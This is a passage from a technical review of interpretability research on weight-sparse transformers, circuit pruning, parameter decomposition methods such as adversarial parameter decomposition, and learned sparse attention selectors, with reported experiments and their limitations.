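The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and examined each by hand for about a day. In the simplest, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form a single token, either `("` or `('`.

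The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token, one to any quotation mark and the other to its type. In simplified numbers:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is roughly constant, so at the end of the string the head attends mostly to the opening token, wherever it is, and copies its quote type, which is 1 or −1. A 1 makes `")` more likely, and a −1 makes `')` more likely.

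The head's output can also be interpreted outside the task. Across all the training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this node as a good example and say others are less clear. They also found that replacing the query with a fixed number on ordinary text raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so a constant describes the query well but not perfectly.

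The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 connect these parts to the rest of the model and may matter on other text. The researchers think someone could have found this circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task, because there are so few edges to check.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

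In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up to make an "open bracket" signal.
2. This head draws equally from every earlier position, so its output is the average of the signal over the text so far. The model uses this average as its estimate of how deeply the list is nested.
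3. A head in layer 4 compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the head makes `]]` more likely.

An average isn't a reliable way to count. Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. One bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model predicts `]`. Two brackets give 0.2, so it predicts `]]`. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, and the model wrongly treats the nested list as flat.

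Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full, unpruned model when they made nested lists longer. They could also produce the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. These are probably the paper's strongest results, because the researchers used the circuit to correctly predict the full model's mistakes on inputs that had played no part in finding it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but there could be other reasons.

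The circuit looks less simple when we count the parts and connections it leaves out. The researchers draw it with seven nodes and four edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The drawing also omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers removed some of these parts because their work seemed redundant, then rescaled the remaining nodes to compensate.

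An attention layer after the bracket-counting head writes to the same channel, and its output there looked like a copy of the earlier signal. To test this, the researchers replaced that output with a rescaled version of the earlier signal. This raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for removing the output, so the later layer is mostly but not entirely redundant. The researchers don't think anyone could easily trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

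The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the position that shows its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. The circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues consider their explanation of it only partial.

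Gao and colleagues point out that their circuits are the same for every input. This is an advantage over attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time. But of the three circuits, only the string-closing one is simple enough that the researchers expect to find it from the weights alone.

### Circuits that pruning creates

A search that selects circuits for right answers can find one that does the task in a way the full model doesn't, and a more thorough search has more chances to find one. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to find the best settings, then adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's outputs.

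Earlier work on image networks gives reason to worry, because the choice of which weights to keep can itself capture part of what a network learns in training. Choosing the right weights to keep can make a network perform well even when all the weights are random. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) also reports that some neurons responded to recognizable concepts after researchers pruned an image network and reset the remaining weights to their initial values.

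Drori looked for the same problem in sparse language models. In one task, the model reads text such as "when Leo went home," and should continue with "he". Drori changed the correct answers so that male names called for "is" and female names for "when", a pattern that isn't English and that the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the new answer a probability of about 0.95. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar result, but 30 nodes is still a very small circuit.

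Other circuits did a real task, but not in the way the full model did it. To choose a pronoun, the full model used an attention head that attended mostly to the name. The pruned circuit had none of the queries or keys needed for this, so its head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large on names and tiny elsewhere. It therefore doesn't show how the model finds the name.

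Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them. A convincing label for a node in the circuit can therefore be wrong for the same node in the full model.

Drori's most direct test compared the circuits with the model on new inputs. The task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In every example used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender.

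The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it must mostly use a method that works in both cases. Drori ran the pruning search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. The same model and settings produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new sentences.

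One cause may be the normalization step before the model's final prediction, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 30 nodes each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and pruning keeps only three. If the stream shrinks to a tenth of its size, normalization multiplies what is left by ten, and the three nodes have the same effect as the original 30. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this can't be the whole explanation.

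Drori replaced ablated activations with zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Gao and colleagues' circuits may therefore be more faithful than Drori's. But when Drori used averages on the simple pronoun task, the circuits had about 100 nodes, which would make them much harder to understand.

### Is the search or the training at fault?

Drori notes that these failures are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They do make the 16-fold figure less certain, because a flawed search could find small but unfaithful circuits more easily in a sparse model. Large contributions that cancel, discussed earlier, could also make the search's results look better. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a search that has to find faithful circuits, to see whether sparse models still have smaller ones.

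Some of the evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on the search. The failure on long lists and the clear pattern in the string-closing head's output both occurred in the full model, and the count of 41 edges comes directly from the weights. These results support the string and bracket circuits, but we can't infer from them how faithful the circuits for the other tasks are.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, report a less favorable result. They trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small and looked for circuits on four standard tasks. On two of them, choosing a later year and choosing a pronoun, removing the circuit lowered the model's score as expected. On the other two, completing code documentation and working out which of two people receives something, removing the circuit barely changed the score or raised it, so the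 model evidently had other ways to do these tasks.

However, the sparsity in this study was much weaker. About 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and activations weren't limited. The study also ranked units by estimated effect instead of learning which to keep, and the original study had found that a similar ranking gave worse circuits. Yan and colleagues' result suggests that moderate sparsity isn't enough to isolate a behavior, at least with this way of finding circuits.

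### Describing one weight at a time

Studying individual weights without looking for a circuit also avoids the pruning problem. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which wrote short Python functions that might identify such tokens, for example by checking whether the current word is "import" or "from".

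To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it either only where the description applied or only where it did not. Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that recovers 10%.

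A description passed if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. It also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, since a description that covered everything would recover the whole effect. For each weight, the researchers kept the best of 100 descriptions and then tested it on new text. The strictest measure required the description to perform well on average over ten more samples, by a margin unlikely to be noise.

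They tested a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, Drori's sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, another dense language model. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strictest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
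| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.)

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same text. The sparse one had about six times as many weights with reliable descriptions. Since the test involves no pruning, this is good evidence that sparse training itself makes weights more readable. Using different language models to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

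Part of the gap may come from the size of each weight's effect. Sparse models have many more weights whose removal noticeably changes the loss, and about a quarter of those had reliable descriptions. A single weight in a dense model usually has such a small effect that its score is mostly noise. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, so effect size can't explain the whole gap.

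Studying a neuron's individual weights can reveal more than studying the neuron as a whole. One neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers. Each of its nine nonzero input weights had its own description, including ones for numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model seemed to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, the 20 strongest included some that responded to these verbs and others that suppressed the neuron on verbs of thought, such as "believed". The other 66 had effects too small to measure.

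Most of the descriptions check only for particular tokens or their immediate neighbors, so they can miss a weight whose role depends on context. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while the model is still inside a string. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect. When a description could also check the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that such short functions can't express.

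Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most of the parameters in these models are interpretable if we count the zeros, which clearly do nothing. But about 99% of the parameters are zero, so this would be true even if nobody could explain a single nonzero weight. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

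### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Scattered zeros prevent a model from using the fastest parts of a modern chip. Some chips can run faster when two weights in every group of four are zero, but this at most doubles the speed, and the researchers gained less than that in practice.

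Training is also inefficient because the method has to calculate updates for every weight to find the few that will be nonzero after each step. Many neurons die during training, which leaves part of the model unused. The researchers expect better software and training methods to help, but they think models with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones.

They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this limit, along with the high cost, in November 2026. More capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, however sparse their weights are. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even the existing small models remain unexplained.

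Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. Their main goal is a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-3. Researchers could use it to learn what to look for in larger models, but only if dense and sparse models compute things in similar ways.

### Bridges to dense models

The most direct way to connect a sparse model to a particular dense one is to train the sparse model to imitate it. Gao and colleagues do this with bridges, small learned functions that convert activations between the models. Before each attention or MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder does the reverse.

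Besides predicting text, the sparse model and the bridges learn to do three things:

- The converted activations should match the real ones in both directions.
- If the dense model runs the early layers and the sparse model takes over, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true if the sparse model starts and the dense one takes over.

During training, each run switches models only once. With eight layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each layer, and the researchers would ideally train on all of them.

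The researchers tried the method on a four-layer dense model. They found a channel in the matching sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string and calculated how this channel would change if the string were single-quoted. They sent that change through the bridge into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

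A second example used a channel that showed whether a line of code began with a word such as "while" or "if" and should therefore end in a colon. The correct continuation of "return True" is a new line. Changing the channel made the dense model more likely to add a colon instead, though the effect was weaker.

These experiments show that a readable channel in a sparse model can identify a direction that affects a dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The bridges compare activations between layers, so the two models can compute those activations differently within each layer. The evidence is also limited to two hand-picked examples in a small model.

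The evidence is weaker still for models trained separately. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different starting points. But two models can predict the same tokens poorly and still process them differently.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They then extracted circuits from the dense version and from one with 75% of its weights at zero. They grouped the connections by layer, component type and role in the task, and compared the ten most important groups in each model. On average, the two lists shared roughly 2.8 groups, compared with 2.7 for random lists weighted by importance.

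When the researchers compared the models' top ten attention heads instead, the average overlap was about half a head with ties broken at random. The overlap had first appeared to be about eight heads, almost entirely because many heads had equal scores and the researchers had broken ties by choosing the head with the lower number.

The low overlap doesn't prove that the models use different methods, since separately trained models can put the same computation in different places. Comparing groups of connections also isn't a very sensitive test. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same sparse model, the overlap score was only 0.78 to 0.80 out of 1, barely above the 0.75 to 0.77 expected by chance. In one pair of circuits they examined closely, both models moved information along the same broad path, from attention to later MLP layers, but used different components.

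## Can a dense model's weights be split into pieces that are rarely used?

Parameter decomposition works on the dense model itself. Without changing the weights, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, and looks for a sum in which any one input needs only a few of them. A weight-sparse model, by contrast, is a different model from the dense ones people use, and so far only a couple of examples connect the two.

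### Splitting a matrix

Each piece, or parameter subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix. It reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u. The whole matrix is then

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. On an input x, subcomponent c contributes the direction u_c times the number v_c · x.

The same weight matrix can be written as many different sums of pieces. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged can be split into one piece that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, or into one piece along (0.71, 0.71) and one along (0.71, −0.71). If every input lies along one of these two diagonals, every input uses both pieces of the first split but only one piece of the second. Which split is sparse therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. A split can also have more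 pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

The pieces themselves are dense. A piece that connects a stream of width 768 to 3,072 neurons has two directions containing 3,840 numbers in total, nearly all of them nonzero.

### From gradients to an adversary

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input. Each component was as large as the whole model, so a hundred components took a hundred times the model's memory. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* switched to rank-one components and trained a network to predict which ones mattered, checking its predictions with random ablations. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models.

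Random ablation was too weak a check for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimizer searching for the worst combination of supposedly unneeded pieces could make the reconstruction worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains against such an optimizer.

VPD trains the subcomponents together with an importance network, which gives each one an importance g at every token position. As in the stochastic version, a mask between g and 1 then scales each subcomponent:

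m = g + (1 − g) r

VPD draws r, a number from 0 to 1, at random for one part of the loss and lets the adversary choose it for another:

loss = ½ KL(random r) + ½ KL(adversarial r) + λ₁ Σ gᵖ + λ₂ Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c) + λ₃ ‖Δ‖²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they match.

The third term is the sparsity penalty, which raises each subcomponent's importance on each token to a power p and sums the results. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, so the penalty for an importance of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to 0.40. This brings the total closer to a count of the subcomponents that matter at all on each token.

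The fourth term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated functions. In some decompositions, there were subcomponents that did one thing when their reading was positive and something unrelated when it was negative. In the formula, s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over all tokens in the batch. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens adds as much to the third term as two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 on 500 tokens. The single subcomponent adds about 9,970 to the fourth term, while the pair adds about 8,970, so splitting it reduces the penalty.

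The last term keeps Δ small. Δ's importance is always zero, so the masks can also remove it, which makes VPD less likely to leave part of the computation in Δ.

The adversary updates its choice of r three times per training step and carries it over from batch to batch. To test a finished decomposition, the researchers start a new adversary that must use the same r for every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many texts instead of exploiting noise in one.

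### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were alive at the end, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents had nonzero importance at each token position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

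The live pieces were unevenly distributed across layers. Layer 0 had 3,709 and layer 1 had only 848, including 15 in its query matrix. Layer 3 used the most pieces per position, with 92.

The researchers then varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens, which gives lower totals than the average-importance rule. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they enlarged transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion.

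The difference comes from VPD's masks. Suppose we replace one piece with ten near-copies, each doing the whole job on a tenth of the texts. Each copy matters less often than the original did, which looks sparser. But on any one text, the other nine copies have an importance of zero, so the masks may leave them on. At an average strength of 0.5, those nine add 4.5 times the correct amount to the output. This raises the error, so training discourages such copies.

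Another comparison is weaker evidence against splitting than the flat count. The researchers matched pieces between small and large decompositions by the similarity of their output directions. In an ordinary transcoder, 57% of the latents in the small dictionary had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But VPD's pieces also vary a lot between training runs. The average similarity between a piece's output direction and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. If many pieces have no close match, few will have more than one, even if splitting occurs.

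It also means the 10,000 pieces aren't a unique list of the model's parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that several decompositions could be equally faithful.

On intruder detection, subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention computations spread across heads

Attribution graphs built from transcoders hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends to a particular word. VPD splits the query and key matrices too, which makes it possible to split the attention score itself. In head h, the score from position t to an earlier position s is a sum over pairs of query pieces c and key pieces c′:

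score = Σ_{c,c′} (v_c · x_t) (u_cʰ · R u_{c′}ʰ) (v_{c′} · x_s)

The first and last factors are the two pieces' readings, each at its own position. The middle factor measures how well their output directions match within the head, and depends only on the weights and the distance between the positions. R is the rotation this model uses to encode distance.

Most query and key pieces have sizable weights in several heads. This is only weak evidence that a computation spans those heads, so Bushnaq and colleagues examined particular query-key pairs. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Together they direct attention to recent positions, especially the previous token, in most of the layer's six heads. When the researchers ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating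 other query pieces had little effect. Studying only the layer's most obvious "previous token" head would have missed most of this computation.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to these boundaries, and one head attends much further back than the others.

In a third, more selective example, one query piece responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It pairs with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Most of this computation takes place in a single head, so not every attention behavior is spread across many heads. The detector is rather crude and can attend from "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers didn't trace how later layers use the result.

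These examples explain why the heads attend where they do, but they come from one layer of a small model, and the researchers chose which pairs to study.

### Six pieces or 150?

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to find the subcomponents responsible. The first used the importances directly as masks, which switches off everything outside the circuit at once. This gave a circuit of six subcomponents that assigns "her" a probability of 0.895. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

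Joint ablation can hide parts whose effects cancel, so the second search used random and adversarial masks. It kept 150 subcomponents. When the researchers tested the six-piece circuit against an adversary, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the right word, but they don't suppress the computations that would favor other words.

The task of closing an angle bracket gave a similar result, with 14 subcomponents in one circuit and 158 in the other. It also showed that the easy test can mislead. Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the original model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the larger circuit left the probability near 1 when the importances served as masks, but under adversarial masks the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

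The larger circuits aren't fully faithful either. The search optimized for predicting the right word instead of matching the model's own probability. With everything else off, the 150 pieces give "her" a probability of 1.000, but this falls to 0.443 under adversarial masks. The researchers explained the main paths but didn't try to understand all 150 pieces. Choosing one pronoun, even in a very small model, therefore takes far more pieces than the six in the diagram.

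### Changing one piece by hand

Because each subcomponent has a single output direction, a researcher can change what it outputs without changing what it responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but much less to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the output direction of one of these with the direction that promotes the token "o", and the edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

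They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. With only ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change in the text around emoticons than the hand edit, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The hand edit might still be useful when examples are scarce, or when someone needs to know exactly what changed. But the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favorable case, in which a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

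### What the masks lose

The decomposition reproduces the model well when every piece is on, but less well when the masks remove pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues also report how far through its original training the model had reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
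| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because the model passed 2.94 after only an eighth of its training. The 205 pieces per position therefore leave out much of what it learned later, perhaps including its subtler abilities.

A longer adversarial search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the model. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8.

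Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust than it is, though they consider complete robustness too strict a demand. Nobody yet knows how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

### The comparison with transcoders

The researchers also replaced all four MLPs at once, either with VPD's pieces or with transcoders. At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP output or active parameters. However, the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output, and VPD to match the model's final predictions, which is closer to what the test measures.

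When they trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table shows the increase in loss:

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
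| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. VPD doesn't describe this model more sparsely at equal loss, but its description degrades less when conditions change.

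### How much complexity is in the importance network?

The importance network is an eight-layer transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 matrices and produces 38,912 importances per position. These sizes imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the language model it helps to describe. It also reads the text in both directions, so it can use later words that the language model hasn't seen. This is useful because a piece of a key matrix may matter at a position only because a later word attends to that position, but it makes the rule for choosing pieces harder to state.

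Whether this undermines the explanation depends on how the masks work. If the importances alone decided which pieces were on, the importance network could compute the answer itself and encode it in the choice of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say that near-perfect reconstruction would be trivial if they trained on such masks. VPD's random and adversarial masks make this much harder, because the output has to stay the same even when pieces outside the chosen set are switched back on. If the output were fully robust to these changes, the importance network would only identify which pieces the model uses. The failures under longer search show that VPD isn't fully robust.

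Even an accurate list of the pieces that matter can be long. Naming 205 pieces out of 9,972 takes about 1,400 bits per token position, while naming the token itself takes fewer than 16. The network also doesn't provide a rule for when each piece matters. Researchers could put the rule into words for the piece that matters on "is" after "it", but they had to compare examples to find it.

### How much is in the interactions?

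Splitting the matrices doesn't split the nonlinear functions between them. Suppose two subcomponents feed the same ReLU neuron, one contributing 2 and the other −1.5. Separately, they would produce outputs of 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Together they produce 0.5, so we can't predict the neuron's output by adding up their separate effects. The model in this study uses the smoother GELU function, which has the same problem. A subcomponent after the nonlinearity takes a mixture of thousands of neurons as input, and each of those neurons can depend on many subcomponents before it.

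VPD's circuit diagrams reduce each interaction to one number. To find the effect of one piece on another, the researchers multiply the first piece's reading by its importance and by the slope of the second piece's reading with respect to the first's. They block paths through other pieces so that the number covers only the direct effect. The number applies to one prompt and doesn't describe how the second piece would respond to a larger change, so the diagram can't compute the model's output by itself.

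Some evidence suggests that the interactions are manageable. The researchers measured how often two pieces strongly feed the same neurons on the same tokens. Many of the large values were for pairs of related pieces or pairs that included one of a few pieces that are almost always active. This makes sense because unrelated computations would disrupt each other if they interacted strongly. But the measure is crude and doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output, and the pieces are still better understood than the computation that combines them.

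### Tying each piece to a feature

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, replaced the large importance network with something closer to an SAE. Their encoder turns activations from the residual stream into sparse latents, and each latent controls one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. If the latent is active, the piece is on. Otherwise it is off. Training minimizes two errors:

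loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²

y is the matrix's real output, and ŷ is the sum of the active pieces' contributions. The second error is the SAE's usual reconstruction error for the residual stream r. The first error is measured at the matrix itself, so training doesn't have to rely on each piece's small effect on the final prediction many layers later.

The researchers tested one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 active pieces per token. The table gives intruder-detection scores, where guessing would score 0.20:

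| Model and matrix | New method | Transcoder variant | VPD | VPD with the local error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

VPD's pieces were nearly unreadable in the two larger models, even with the local error added. This is a serious reason to doubt that VPD scales well, although Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose a whole model at once and say it needs careful tuning.

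The pieces also allowed more precise changes than VPD's did. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and removed the pieces that most affected a chosen latent. In Qwen, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that latent as when they removed random pieces. The same ratio for VPD was 0.9.

But the new method drops the two constraints that made VPD's pieces more than a readable approximation. The pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix, and training doesn't test whether the inactive ones can be switched back on. Since each piece belongs to one latent, the method may also bring back the problems of learned dictionaries. For example, if a latent splits in a larger dictionary, its piece will split too. The researchers treat a transcoder as a special case of their approach, and the two scored about the same on Qwen's attention matrix.

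In their most detailed test, they split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces and looked for a known circuit that works out which of two people receives something. They found pieces that respond to repeated names and feed a later attention head, as they expected from earlier work. Removing one query piece and one key piece from that head's weights largely suppressed its characteristic attention pattern. This is evidence that those two pieces help produce the pattern, but the researchers knew the circuit in advance. Some pieces were also less specific than they had hoped. For example, one responded to any word after a name, rather than only to words after "John".

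### Pieces with fewer connections

Yan and colleagues, whose sparse version of GPT-2 gave mixed results in the previous section, developed their main method for dense models. Sparse weight decomposition, published in August 2026, approximates a matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one rank-one unit. Unlike VPD's pieces, each unit reads from only some of the inputs and writes to only some of the outputs. No network chooses which units to use for each token. To find a circuit, the researchers rank the units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the top ones.

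The method needs little training because it adjusts A and B in turn to reproduce the matrix's outputs on sample text. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, a few thousand tokens were enough to get close to the original model's loss, while transcoders and a variant of VPD needed about a million. The original VPD never got close enough for the researchers to include it in their comparison of circuits.

At equal loss, the circuits needed fewer connections than those built from transcoders or the VPD variant. This held on four tasks in GPT-2 and for single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Part of the advantage comes from how connections are counted, since choosing a dense piece adds all of its connections. The units also aren't very sparse. In one setting with 768 units, A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W, which is still about 1,500 connections per unit, compared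 with 3,840 for a dense piece.

The product AB also fits W more closely on ordinary text than a comparison of the weights alone would suggest. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, AB differed from W by about 41% in relative size. Fitting AB to the weights without any text reduced the difference to 37% but raised the loss more. The approximation is therefore best in the directions that ordinary text uses, and may be much worse on unusual inputs.

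Errors add up when the method replaces many matrices. With all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small replaced, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, using less than 1% as many tokens as the model trained with sparse weights, which reached about the same loss (3.45). The resulting circuits worked on all four tasks, including the two where the sparse-trained model's circuits had failed. But after that training, researchers are studying a modified copy instead of the original dense model.

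Some units had recognizable roles. In a circuit for choosing a later year, four of the six units the researchers examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. But units that feed the GELU function interacted broadly through it, and the researchers warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

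## Do sparse attention patterns show how information moves?

An attention pattern looks easier to follow than a list of weights, and if nearly all its entries were zero, the rest might show how information moves through the text. "Sparse attention" can mean different things. Engineers restrict which positions a model attends to so that it runs faster. Some interpretability researchers retrain a model to attend to as few positions as possible. Others leave the model unchanged and fit sparse dictionaries to the input or output vectors of its attention layers.

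### Choosing tokens for speed

In an ordinary transformer, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. The simplest way to limit this growth is a fixed window, where each token can attend only to, for example, the last few thousand positions. The designers set the attention outside the window to zero, so those zeros are no evidence of what the model has learned.

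Several recent models learn which tokens to read instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small selector, the "lightning indexer", scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_{t,j} · ReLU(q_{t,j} · k_s)

The sum runs over the selector's own heads. Each head j has a query q and a weight w that depend on the current token, and all the heads share one key k for each earlier token. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs attention only on those, which means it uses 1.6% of the tokens in a 128,000-token text and all of them in a 2,000-token text.

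The selector has its own queries and keys, separate from those of the main attention (*AttentionIndex*, 2026), so a zero means that the selector excluded a token, not that the heads did. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the selector first learns to match the layer's full attention, combined across its heads, while the rest of the model stays frozen. Then the whole model trains with the selection switched on. The selector therefore learns roughly which tokens the heads as a group attend to most, but not which head attended to a token or why.

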